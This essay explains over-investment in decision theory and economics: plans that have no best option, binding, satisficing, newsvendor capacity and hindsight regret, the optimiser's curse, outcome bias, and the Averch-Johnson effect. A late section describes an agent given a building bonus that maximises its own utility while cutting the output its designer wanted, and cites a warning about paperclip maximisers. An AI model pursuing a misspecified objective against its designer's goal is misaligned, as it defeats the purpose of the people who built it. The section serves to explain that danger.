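$$V(k) = 0.9^k(1+k).$$

| Periods spent building | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.00 | 3.28 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 2.55 |

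The best plans are to build for eight or nine periods, each worth about 3.87. An agent that built for 20 periods would be over-investing by its own standard. But the best length of time to build depends heavily on the risk. If the chance of losing everything were 1 per cent per period, the agent should build for 98 or 99 periods.

Even a steady risk of losing everything doesn't always make it worth stopping. Suppose the payoff doubles with each period of building instead of rising by 1. If the risk is 10 per cent per period, each further period multiplies the expected payoff by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent should always continue. After 20 periods it would have only a 12 per cent chance of still having anything, but the expected payoff would be more than 127,000 times what it could have had at the start.

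Bounded utility and a constant risk of total loss together guarantee that a best plan exists. As the agent keeps building, its chance of collecting anything shrinks towards zero, and bounded utility can't grow enough to compensate. If the agent with the doubling payoff has the utility function $y/(1+y)$, it should build for either two or three periods, both of which give an expected utility of 0.648.

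These results could suggest that the absence of a best plan matters only to immortals. *Paradoxes and infinity*, a Crooked Timber blog post responding to Arntzenius and colleagues, is sceptical about drawing practical lessons from such puzzles. Arntzenius and colleagues don't want to save decision theory by banning infinite choices or unbounded utilities, which they call a "craven line of retreat" to be considered only as a last resort.

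In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that best plans are rare even in ordinary life. An office robot might compare a plan to deliver a document to one office with a plan to deliver it to another. Adding a useful but unrelated step, such as recharging the battery afterwards, can make the worse plan better than its competitor. The other plan can then be extended too. Since plans can nearly always be extended like this, Pollock concludes that a rational agent can't be required to find one that beats all its competitors.

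He proposes comparing "master plans", each of which combines everything the agent has so far decided to do. He rejects comparing "universal plans", which cover everything an agent will do for the rest of its existence, because no real agent could work one out. An agent that tracked just 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for about $10^{90}$ situations.

This is a serious objection for real agents, but an ideal maximiser has no limits on its reasoning and can compare universal plans. If there are only finitely many plans, one must be at least as good as all the others. So Pollock's argument does not show that an ideal agent with a finite life and finitely many options lacks a best plan.

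### Binding oneself to stop

One proposed remedy is for the agent to bind itself in advance. The builder could set a machine to cash in after a million periods, with no way to change the setting later. This would prevent the builder from building for ever, but there would still be no best plan, because setting the machine for a million and one periods would have been better.

Arntzenius and colleagues use a different story to show how much binding can matter. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the pieces utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and gives losing the Garden a utility of −10. Whatever else Eve takes, she does better by taking the next piece as well. But if she takes every piece, she ends up with 1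 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 if she takes none and about 0.999 if she takes only the first ten.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve chooses all her pieces at once, she should reject the plan of taking them all, even though each piece is worth taking on its own. If she chooses one piece at a time but can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million and then stopping. If she can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, they accept that she is rationally required to take every piece.

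To make this easier to believe, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so she should recommend taking piece 37, and the others should reason the same way. The advisers are in much the same position as the players in Tullock's contest, because each choice is best given the others, but together they are worse than a joint plan that nobody could have carried out alone.

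According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Eve's fault is that she can't bind herself, not that she is irrational. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

Meacham argues that we should reject the Binding Principle. Philosophers had earlier appealed to a similar principle about mixed acts, which leave a choice to a random device, and he thinks both are problematic for similar reasons. He also traces the Binding Principle's consequences for other debates, including the one over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects a person not to take a second box, which contains a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, recommends taking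 both boxes, and people who follow it usually leave with only a thousand dollars. If they could have bound themselves before the prediction, they would have committed to taking one box. The Binding Principle would therefore let causal decision theorists dismiss the complaint that their theory makes people poorer.

Meacham also distinguishes two meanings of binding. An agent might have extra options that lead directly to the result of following a plan, or it might have the willpower to stick to a plan. Arntzenius and colleagues need the first. This matters for judging Eve's choices, because if she could have committed herself to the first million pieces, she had a better plan and failed to take it. If she couldn't, comparing her choices with that plan is like comparing a Tullock contestant with one that has a treaty.

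Unlike Eve, who should take the next piece whatever she will do later, the builder should wait only if it will eventually cash in. If it knows that it would otherwise build for ever, it should cash in immediately, because $1+k$ is better than nothing.

Suppose instead that the agent knows it will make the best choice next period. It could cash in then for $2+k$, so its position next period must be worth at least that much, and it should wait now. But the same argument applies in every period, so it would wait forever and receive nothing. That contradicts the assumption that its next choice would be the best. An agent that can't bind itself therefore can't both make the best choice in every period and correctly foresee what it will do.

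### Settling for a good-enough plan

Another proposal is to accept a plan that is good enough instead of requiring the best one. Meacham adopts a version of this rule for cases where no act has the highest expected utility. If the expected utilities have an upper bound, the agent may choose any act whose expected utility is within some tiny margin of it. If they have no upper bound, the agent may choose any act whose expected utility is above some very high level.

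With the utility function $y/(1+y)$ and a margin of 0.001, the builder may stop after 998 periods or any larger number. The rule excludes building for ever, which has a utility of 0. But the margin is arbitrary, and a smaller one would require more building. Arntzenius and colleagues prefer to rank the options when there is no upper bound. On their view, a person who asks for two years of life acts better than one who asks for one year, but no choice is simply the rational one.

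Philosophers disagree about whether settling for less is rational when something better is always available. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker discusses a genie who offers any level of well-being a person names. Roy Sorensen holds that every choice in such a case is irrational, because the person could always have asked for more. Pollock and several others think it is rational to choose some very high level. On Tucker's account, someone who does so may still want as much well-being as possible and accept a limited amount only because there is no best option.

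A rule of this kind works better for choosing a whole plan than for deciding what to do in each period. *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) points out that even if an agent is allowed to stop once it has produced enough, it is also allowed to postpone stopping, because that keeps an even larger total within reach. So it can put off stopping for ever without ever making a forbidden choice. The article suggests that probably the only way to avoid this is to judge rules instead of single acts. The builder might, for example, adopt the rule of cashing in after 998 periods and then follow it.

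### Saving that nobody ever spends

Growth economists have long had to deal with endless accumulation, because their models often have no final date. In a simple case, a family has a fund of 100. At the start of each year it spends some of the money, and the rest grows by one ninth by the next year. The family weights each year's utility 0.9 times as heavily as the previous year's, and spending $c$ in a year gives it utility $\log c$.

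Because growth of one ninth offsets the weight of 0.9, moving a little spending from one year to the next makes the family better off only if its spending in the two years is unequal. It should therefore spend the same amount every year, but this doesn't determine the amount. If it spends 10 a year, the fund stays at 100 for ever. If it spends 5 a year, the fund keeps growing and reaches about 193 after ten years. No transfer between neighbouring years would improve either plan, yet spending 5 a year is worse than spending 10.

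The transversality condition rules out the worse plan. In this example it is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} 0.9^t\,u'(c_t)\,W_t = 0,$$

where $W_t$ is the size of the fund in year $t$, $c_t$ is that year's spending, and $u'(c_t)$ is the extra utility per unit from spending slightly more in that year. The condition means that the value of the remaining fund, measured in today's utility, must shrink towards zero. It doesn't require the fund itself to disappear. When the family spends 10 a year, the fund remains at 100 but its present value falls towards zero. When it spends only 5, the present value of the fund approaches 50, so half of the original 100 is in effect never spent. Multiplied by the extra utility of 1/5 per unit, this gives a limit of 10 instead of 0.

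In standard models of this type, a plan is optimal if it satisfies the transversality condition and no transfer between neighbouring years would improve it. The family that spends 5 a year has a best plan, which an ideal maximiser would follow by spending 10 a year. The family is over-investing in the plainest sense, since it saves more than that plan requires.

But the transversality condition can help to identify a best plan only if one exists. Suppose the family's utility is the amount it spends, and it gives each year 0.95 times the weight of the year before. Every unit it saves for another year is then worth about 5.6 per cent more to it. As with a bottle of EverBetter Wine, the family always does better by waiting another year, but gets nothing if it waits for ever.

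### Whether endless building is over-investment

The builder that never stops does over-invest by its own standard, because every plan that stops involves less building and yields more. Even cashing in at once would yield 1 instead of 0. But this is not a case of an ideal maximiser over-investing, because such an agent has no best plan to take. It remains true that ideal maximisers never over-invest, but the builder cannot use that claim to choose a plan.

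We could use "maximiser" more loosely, for an agent that sees which of any two plans is better and settles on some plan that isn't the worst. Such an agent will eventually stop investing. Whatever plan it chooses, every smaller investment would have done worse and a longer plan would have done better. So when there is no best plan, an agent that stops will always have invested too little by its own standard, whereas the familiar worry is that it will accumulate too many tools.

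Unlimited over-investment comes instead from comparing cashing in now with cashing in one period later and taking whichever is better. This procedure finds the best plan when there is an 11-period deadline, or when payoffs rise by 1 and there is a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. Without such a deadline or risk, the agent keeps building forever. A designer who tested it only on tasks with deadlines could easily mistake it for an ideal maximiser.

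## Too much in hindsight, or by another's probabilities

The narrow claim concerns what an agent expects when choosing. A factory owner can choose the best plan by that standard and still end the year with idle machines. A visitor could then correctly say that, in hindsight, the owner built too much.

An investment is excessive ex post if a smaller available one would have done better in the circumstances that actually arose. Let $u(\pi,s)$ be the utility of plan $\pi$ in state $s$, and let $s_0$ be the actual state. Then $\pi$ is excessive ex post when there is a plan $\pi'$ in $A$ such that

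$$k(\pi') < k(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad u(\pi',s_0) > u(\pi,s_0).$$

The judge still uses the agent's own utility function and the alternatives the agent had. Only the probabilities have changed, because the judge now knows which state is actual.

### Capacity that usually stands partly idle

Suppose a firm has to choose its capacity before it learns how much its customers will want. Each unit of capacity costs 2, and each unit that the firm uses earns 10. The firm thinks demand is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and its utility is simply its profit. If it builds $q$ units and demand turns out to be $D$, its profit is

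$$10\min(q,D) - 2q.$$

The firm has no rivals, so an idle unit achieves nothing here, unlike the spare plant that kept a competitor away.

Each unit of capacity costs 2. It earns 10 only if demand exceeds the $q$ units already built, which has probability $1-q/100$. Adding a unit is worthwhile as long as $10(1-q/100)$ is greater than 2, so the firm should stop at 80. Its expected profit from building $q$ units is $8q - q^2/20$.

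| Capacity built | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 140 | 240 | 300 | 320 | 300 |
| Chance that some of it stands idle | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Expected idle units | 2 | 8 | 18 | 32 | 50 |

With the best capacity of 80 units, the firm has idle units in 80 per cent of cases. On average 32 units stand idle, while it turns away only 2 units of demand. If it built 50 units to match the average demand, it would have far fewer idle units but expect a profit of only 275.

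Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing how many people will want one. Let $c_o$ be the loss on a unit that nobody needs, and $c_u$ the profit missed on a unit that customers wanted and the firm didn't have. The general rule, which *Newsvendor problem* derives, is to choose the $q$ for which

$$P(D \le q) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}.$$

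In the example, $c_o$ is 2 and $c_u$ is 8, so the right-hand side is 0.8. The left-hand side is the chance that demand will not exceed capacity, so the two costs determine how often a firm that chooses well should expect to have built too much.

Businesses face the same calculation. Teaching slides from Seoul National University describe a wetsuit maker that buys a suit for \$110, sells it for \$190 and clears leftovers at \$90. Each unsold suit loses \$20 and each missed sale loses \$80, so the ratio is again 0.8. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 3,192 and a standard deviation of 1,181, as the slides assume, the firm should order about 4,186 suits, nearly 1,000 more than average demand. In a similar exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shoe seller loses \$10 on each surplus pair and forgoes \$20 on each pair it is short. It should expect to have shoes left over in two seasons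 out of three.

Maximising expected utility doesn't always lead to spare capacity. If each unit in the first example cost 8 instead of 2, the firm should build only 20 units, and some would stand idle in just 20 per cent of cases. It would usually wish afterwards that it had built more.

### Hindsight regret and the value of knowing

Hindsight regret is the gap between the utility an agent obtained and the most it could have obtained had it known the state. The agent need not feel anything. If demand is 50, the firm with 80 units earns 340, but it could have earned 400 by building 50. Its regret is 60, or 2 for each of its 30 idle units. If demand is 90, the firm earns 640 but could have earned 720 by building 90, so its regret is 80, or 8 for each of the 10 units it lacked.

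A firm that always knew demand in advance would build exactly that much and make 8 on every unit. Since average demand is 50, its expected profit would be 400. The firm that doesn't know demand expects 320, so its expected hindsight regret is 80. Idle units account for 64 of this and missed sales for the other 16.

| Capacity built | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret from idle units | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
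| Expected regret from missed sales | 256 | 144 | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 260 | 160 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The capacity with the highest expected profit also has the lowest expected regret. This is true in general, and the proof also shows why the gap of 80 equals the expected value of perfect information. For any act $a$ and state $s$, let the regret be

$$R(a,s) = \max_b u(b,s) - u(a,s).$$

Taking expectations over the states gives

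$$E[R(a,s)] = E\big[\max_b u(b,s)\big] - E[u(a,s)].$$

The first term on the right is what the agent would expect if it learned the state before choosing. It doesn't depend on $a$, so the act with the highest expected utility has the lowest expected regret. For that act, which we can call $a^*$,

$$E[R(a^*,s)] = E\big[\max_b u(b,s)\big] - \max_a E[u(a,s)].$$

The right-hand side is now the expected value of perfect information. The proof assumes that every state has a best act and that the probabilities of the states don't depend on what the agent chooses or whether it learns the state.

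The investor choosing between a stock and a bond illustrates the same identity. Buying the bond leads to a regret of 2 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The good state has a probability of 2/3, so the expected regret is 4/3, which equals the value of perfect information.

An ideal maximiser should expect some regret unless it is certain that its chosen act will turn out to be at least as good as any other, although it can't yet tell which other choice will turn out to have been better. In the capacity example, demand has almost no chance of being exactly 80, so the firm is practically certain that some other capacity will turn out to have been better. It gives a probability of 0.8 to that capacity being smaller.

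So an ideal maximiser can expect to find, in hindsight, that it over-invested, and this gives it no reason to invest less. The firm could reduce the chance of idle capacity from 80 per cent to 20 per cent by building only 20 units, but this would more than halve its expected profit. Similarly, a firm that buys machines and sells them when demand proves low may have been right to do both.

*The Truth Pays*, a philosophical article on why true beliefs are worth having, argues that true information has a precise value relative to a given decision problem. The firm should pay up to 80 to learn demand before it builds. If it had to build 80 units, the same information would be worth nothing to it. It would also have no hindsight regret, because it could not have built less.

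### Disappointment and the optimiser's curse

An agent can do better than it forecast and still have over-invested in hindsight. The firm forecasts a profit of 320 from building 80 units, and it earns more than that whenever demand exceeds 48. If demand is 60, its profit is 440, but it could have earned 480 by building only 60 units. The probability that it both beats its forecast and over-invests in hindsight is 32 per cent, the chance that demand falls between 48 and 80.

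An ideal maximiser's expected disappointment is zero by its own credences. Its forecast is the probability-weighted average of the utilities it might obtain, so the possible shortfalls and windfalls cancel out. Hindsight regret doesn't cancel out because it is never negative.

Real planners, however, often find that their chosen projects fall short of forecasts on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this can happen even when the estimate for each option is unbiased. In their example, three options all have a true value of 0, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

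Picking the option with the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive, so the chosen option tends to disappoint. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post, notes that with 30 options of equal value the expected disappointment is about twice the standard deviation of the errors. Real differences between the options reduce it, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler's original paper reported. Their 2007 correction explained that a simulation error had made most of the figures for unequal options too low. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. The planner still picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

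The remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value. Even if the estimates are right on average for any given true value, the average true value of options with a given estimate may differ from that estimate. A planner knows only the estimates, so it needs the average true value given those estimates. Smith and Winkler propose starting with a prior distribution over the true values and updating it by Bayes' rule. The planner then ranks the options by their updated averages.

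This can change the choice as well as the forecast. A commenter on the blog post describes ten boxes of coins. One has an accurate label showing 50 coins, and the other nine have unreliable labels, the highest of which shows 60. All nine actually contain 45. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins. Suppose instead that they know that the contents of unreliable boxes vary around a mean of 45 with a standard deviation of 5, and that the labels have errors with a standard deviation of 10. If both distributions are normal, the expected number of coins in the box marked 60 is

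$$45 + \frac{5^2}{5^2+10^2}\,(60-45) = 48,$$

so they should take the box marked 50.

The same mistake can cause genuine over-investment. A planner who takes estimates at face value may choose an ambitious expansion over a modest one because the estimate for the ambitious one contains a larger error. An ideal maximiser wouldn't do this, because its expected utilities reflect how unreliable each estimate is.

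Another commenter objects that the corrected estimates have the same problem. They don't if the prior and the assumed errors are right, because each corrected estimate is then the average true value given everything the planner knows, and picking the highest introduces no further bias. But if the prior is too optimistic, the planner will still be disappointed on average. *Inference on Winners* deals with the selection directly, using estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid given that the option was selected for having the highest estimate.

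The ideal maximiser's results can be expected to match its forecasts on average only according to its own credences. Someone who thinks its prior is too optimistic should expect the results to fall short.

### A judge with different probabilities

Suppose that, before anyone knows demand, an outside judge thinks every amount from 0 to 50 is equally likely. By the judge's credences, building $q$ units has an expected profit of $8q - q^2/10$ for capacities up to 50. The best capacity is therefore 40, with an expected profit of 160. The firm's 80 units have an expected profit of only 90, because average demand of 25 would bring in 250 and the capacity costs 160. The judge can say that the firm is over-investing even though both care only about the firm's profit.

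The judge's criticism is ex ante and concerns the firm's beliefs about demand. A single result doesn't settle whether the criticism is right. If demand turned out to be 49, the firm would earn 330 with 80 units, compared with 320 if it had built the 40 the judge advised. But the judge had allowed for that possibility, and 40 would still have been the better choice by the judge's credences.

The firm can make the opposite criticism. By its credences, building 40 units has an expected profit of 240, compared with 320 for building 80, so the judge's plan under-invests. The firm and the judge have both calculated correctly, but they started from different beliefs.

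To decide between them, we need to know what evidence each had. Suppose they agreed that demand could be anything from 0 to 100, but the judge has since read a market survey that reliably shows whether demand will be above or below 50. If the firm could read the survey before building, it would build 40 units if demand was going to be below 50, with an expected profit of 160, and 90 units if it was going to be above 50, with an expected profit of 560. The two results are equally likely, so the firm's expected profit before reading the survey would be 360, which is 40 more than without the survey.

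If the survey cost 60, the firm was right not to buy it. The judge knows better what to build, but the firm made no mistake given the evidence it had. If the survey was free, an ideal maximiser would have read it and built 40 units. If the firm and the judge have exactly the same evidence and still disagree, the judge has to argue that this evidence doesn't support the firm's credences. An ideal maximiser can have unsupported credences, since its credences need not be reasonable.

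Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006) study a related standard for newsvendor decisions. They compare a seller who has only partial information about the distribution of demand with one who knows the whole distribution, though neither knows what demand will be. If the judge's distribution is the true one, the firm's expected hindsight regret is 110, all of it from idle units. A firm that knew the distribution would build 40 units and have an expected regret of 40. So 40 of the firm's 110 comes from ordinary uncertainty about demand, and the other 70 from having the wrong distribution.

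### How people judge decisions after the event

People often confuse the quality of a decision with the quality of its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this in five experiments. They told participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, and then the outcome. Since the outcome added nothing to what participants knew about the decision, any effect it had on their ratings was a bias.

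In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 higher after a success. The researchers asked the last eight participants whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no had also given higher ratings after a success.

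The second experiment included a decision about whether to buy information. A woman had a 5 per cent chance of having cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reached 20 per cent. An X-ray would detect 80 per cent of cancers but give a false alarm for 20 per cent of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the probability of cancer only to about 17 per cent, so the X-ray had costs and risks but could not justify treatment. Participants rated the physician's decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When the physician ordered the X-ray, the ratings were 16.8 if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. When the physician skipped it, they were −1.0 and −9.3.

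The outcome affected the ratings in both cases, but participants also preferred the physician who over-invested in information. The wording may have encouraged this preference, since participants learned that the physician would have treated the woman after a positive result.

Baron and Hershey's third experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. One man could take \$200 or an 80 per cent chance of \$300. If he gambled, participants rated his decision at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the \$200, they rated it at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. He received \$200 in both of these cases, so the difference depended only on what he had missed, and participants in effect marked him down for his hindsight regret.

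Participants may have taken a bad result as a sign of poor skill, so in the fourth experiment the researchers specified that the physician did not perform the operation and knew nothing that participants didn't. They also left out ratings from people who said that outcomes should count. The bias remained, and it also affected predictions of the physician's future competence.

The fifth experiment tested whether a decision's outcome would sway participants even when they had a sound reason to judge the decision the other way. Another student chose between an ordinary deck, with equal numbers of red and black cards, and a mystery deck with unknown proportions. Red cards won money for both the student and the participant. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck first, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after drawing a black card, which suggests the mystery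 deck contains fewer red cards, but not after drawing a red one. Even so, when the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

The original samples were small, and in the first four experiments the same people saw both outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The physician's decision was rated 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are large, about 1.1 and 0.8 standard deviations, but they come from a single scenario.

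Most of the people in this replication thought the outcome *should* count. Their average answers were above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Many of them were therefore applying a standard they accepted, whereas most of the students Baron and Hershey asked were violating their own. But a weaker bias also appeared among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count.

Expertise doesn't remove the bias either. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, describes a study in which experienced pilots judged decisions in simulated flights more harshly when those decisions led to poor results. Aiyer and colleagues also cite evidence that basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategies after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to be very informative.

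*Lessons from Luck* (2026) looks for a similar effect in AI agents that write lessons from earlier runs into memory. The researchers held the task, the decision and the available information constant, and tested whether a lesson based on a chance outcome changed the model's next choice of tool. In an exploratory analysis, some lessons did, but the paper doesn't estimate how often real agents face such situations.

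A judge who knows that a plant stood idle could easily make the same mistake. Baron and Hershey cite writers who worried that people were being punished for bad luck, and one of their examples is a 1984 article about excess capacity and abandoned plants at public utilities. Hindsight bias can make matters worse. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know what happened overestimate how likely others would have thought it beforehand. A judge with this bias may believe that the owner should have expected low demand, and so mistake an ex post criticism for an ex ante one.

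### When bad results are evidence of poor beliefs

We can still learn something about a decision from its outcome. The experiments ruled this out by giving participants all the information the decision-maker had, but people judging decisions outside the laboratory rarely have all of it. Baron and Hershey accept that if we know only the outcome, it is reasonable to suspect that a disaster resulted from a bad decision. They also accept that we can learn about probabilities from outcomes. For example, we can learn something about the proportions of an unknown deck by drawing cards from it, though not if we already know the deck is ordinary and replace the card each time.

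A bad result counts against the firm's credences only to the extent that some rival view made it more likely. Suppose demand is drawn independently each season from the same distribution, which the firm thinks is uniform from 0 to 100 and the judge thinks is uniform from 0 to 50. Any given demand below 50 is twice as likely on the judge's view, because that view spreads its probability over half the range. Each season with demand below 50 therefore doubles the odds in favour of the judge's view, while a single season with demand above 50 rules it out. If we began by thinking the firm's view ten times as likely as the judge's, four low seasons would make the judge's view 1.6 times as likely as the firm's, and seven would make it about 13 times as likely.

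Counting the seasons with idle capacity is much less informative, because the firm expected idle units 80 per cent of the time. If its credences were right, the chance of ten seasons in a row with idle units would be about 11 per cent, while the chance of ten in a row with demand below 50 would be only about one in a thousand. A critic should therefore compare actual demand with the firm's forecasts. Frequent full use would be more suspicious than frequent idle capacity, since a firm that used all 80 units in eight seasons out of ten would probably have been building too little.

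The judge also has to look at the whole record. The wetsuit maker's individual forecasts were often far off, but they were about right on average. It forecast sales of 6,490 for one suit and sold only 3,673, yet across its products actual demand averaged 99.75 per cent of the forecast, according to the Seoul National University slides. Similarly, if a thousand firms had the right credences, about one of them would have ten low seasons in a row by chance, and its record alone would make its credences look wrong.

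The seasons must also provide separate evidence. If ten branches of a business all have low demand during the same recession, their results may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. And even a long record of low demand shows only that the firm's credences were inaccurate. To show that they were unreasonable from the start, the judge has to point to evidence the firm had before it built, or could have obtained by then at a worthwhile price.

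The firm should learn from the same record. Suppose it can choose its capacity afresh each season and initially thinks its own distribution ten times as likely as the judge's. It should start with 78 units and, after seven low seasons, cut its capacity to about 42. If it initially gave the judge's distribution no credence and considered no other distribution, it would keep building 80 units however long demand stayed low. It would still be maximising expected utility by its own credences, and the judge's complaint would be about its prior.

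## Too much for the designer's goal

The firm and the outside judge had different beliefs about demand, but both wanted the firm to make a profit. Two parties can also agree about every probability and want different things. A designer has some purpose for a machine, but the machine maximises its own utility function, which may fit that purpose badly. If so, the machine can choose the plan with the highest expected utility and still invest far too much in capacity for the designer's purpose.

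Let $u_D$ be a utility function that represents the designer's goal. A plan is excessive by that goal when an available plan that invests less has a higher expected value of $u_D$. The expectations still use the agent's credences, so any disagreement with the agent's ranking of plans comes only from the difference in utility functions. The proof of the narrow claim doesn't rule out this kind of excess, because the best plan by the agent's own utility function may do badly by $u_D$.

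### A bonus for building

Consider again the factory that runs for 11 periods. Its designer wants output and nothing else, but worries that the agent in charge will neglect to build. The designer therefore adds a bonus worth 6 units of output for each period of building. The agent now maximises

$$(1+k)(11-k) + 6k.$$

| Periods spent building | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
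| Output | 36 | 35 | 32 | 27 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Agent's utility | 66 | 71 | 74 | 75 | 74 | 71 | 66 |

The agent builds for eight periods and makes 27 units. Without the bonus, it would have built for five and made 36. If the designer had set the bonus at 12, the agent would have built for all 11 periods and made nothing, because that plan would have a utility of 132, compared with 96 for the five-period plan.

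Arbital warns against giving a paperclip maximiser a separate term for resources because of this danger. The agent makes no mistake, since it knows it will produce only 27 units. Better reasoning by the agent wouldn't help the designer, who would do better with a careless agent that stopped after five periods out of habit.

### A firm with a capped return

Economists have studied a similar problem in the regulation of monopolies. A regulator wants a power or telephone company to supply its customers cheaply, so it limits the company's earnings to a percentage of its capital. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, argued that a profit-maximising firm under such a limit doesn't produce its output at the lowest cost. The firm's investment looks excessive by the goal of the regulator, which didn't create the firm but did design the rules under which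 it makes its profit.

Suppose the firm pays $r = 8$ per cent a year for its capital, and the regulator allows it to earn up to $s = 10$ per cent. According to lecture notes called *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, regulators typically set $s$ above $r$ because they can't determine the cost of capital exactly and must not set the limit below it. Each extra 100 of capital costs the firm 8 and allows it to earn up to 10, so if the limit is binding, its profit can grow by 2.

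To see how this affects the firm's choices, let $K$ be its capital, $L$ its labour, $w$ the wage and $R(K,L)$ its revenue. Its profit is $R - wL - rK$, and the regulator requires that

$$\frac{R - wL}{K} \le s.$$

When the limit binds, we can find the best plan by attaching a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint and maximising

$$R - wL - rK - \lambda\,(R - wL - sK).$$

The multiplier is the amount by which profit would rise if the regulator allowed the firm to earn slightly more. Writing $R_K$ and $R_L$ for the revenue from one more unit of capital or labour, the first-order conditions are

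$$(1-\lambda)R_L = (1-\lambda)w \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\lambda)R_K = r - \lambda s.$$

The second condition gives $\lambda = (r-R_K)/(s-R_K)$. Without the limit, the firm would add capital until $R_K = r$. With the limit, it adds more capital than this, so with diminishing returns $R_K$ is below $r$, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. We can then divide the first condition by $1-\lambda$ to get $R_L = w$.

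Capital and labour add to revenue only by adding to output. The ratio of $R_K$ to $R_L$ is therefore the same as the ratio of their marginal products, $F_K$ and $F_L$, which are the amounts of output that one more unit of each would add. Combining the two conditions gives

$$\frac{F_K}{F_L} = \frac{r}{w} - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{s-r}{w} < \frac{r}{w}.$$

A firm that produced its output at the lowest cost would make this ratio equal to $r/w$, so that the last pound it spent on capital added as much output as the last pound it spent on labour. The regulated firm keeps substituting capital for labour beyond that point, even though an extra pound spent on capital then adds less output than one spent on labour.

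### How much extra capital?

For example, suppose the wage is 1, output is $q = K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$, and demand gives the firm revenue of about $2.53\,q^{3/4}$. Without regulation, the firm would use 100 units of capital and 16 of labour. Its revenue would be 32, so it would earn 16 per cent on its capital and make a profit of 8.

With a limit of 10 per cent, the firm makes the most profit with 256 of capital and 25.6 of labour. Its revenue is 51.2 and its profit is 5.12, or 2 per cent of its capital. The last unit of capital brings in 0.05 a year but costs 0.08, while the last unit of labour brings in exactly its wage.

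The cheapest way of producing the same output would use about 187 of capital and 29.9 of labour. The firm won't adopt this plan, because at the same price it would earn 11.4 per cent on its capital and exceed the limit. It could comply by charging less, but then its profit would be at most 2 per cent of 187, or about 3.7.

The firm has 37 per cent more capital than it needs for its output, but its total costs are only 2.6 per cent higher than necessary, because the extra capital saves labour. Under regulation, customers also get nearly twice the output they would get from an unregulated monopoly, at a price about 15 per cent lower. The regulator can reasonably say both that the firm over-invests and that the limit is better than no limit.

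The regulator cannot solve the problem by moving the permitted return closer to the cost of capital, even though this reduces the reward for each unit. *The Averch-Johnson Effect* calls the opposite view a misunderstanding, and the example supports this.

| Permitted return | 16% | 12% | 10% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 178 | 256 | 316 |
| Capital needed to produce the same output most cheaply | 100 | 147 | 187 | 215 |
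| Profit | 8.0 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

As the limit tightens, the firm has to spread its earnings over more capital to stay within it. A limit of 16 per cent has no effect because the unregulated firm would earn exactly that. If the limit were exactly 8 per cent, the firm would make no profit however much it invested, so it would have no reason to prefer any particular mix of capital and labour.

The lecture notes add that a regulated firm doesn't necessarily use more capital per worker, or produce more, than it would without regulation. Both happen in this example, but the general result only compares the firm's mix of capital and labour with the cheapest mix for the output it has chosen.

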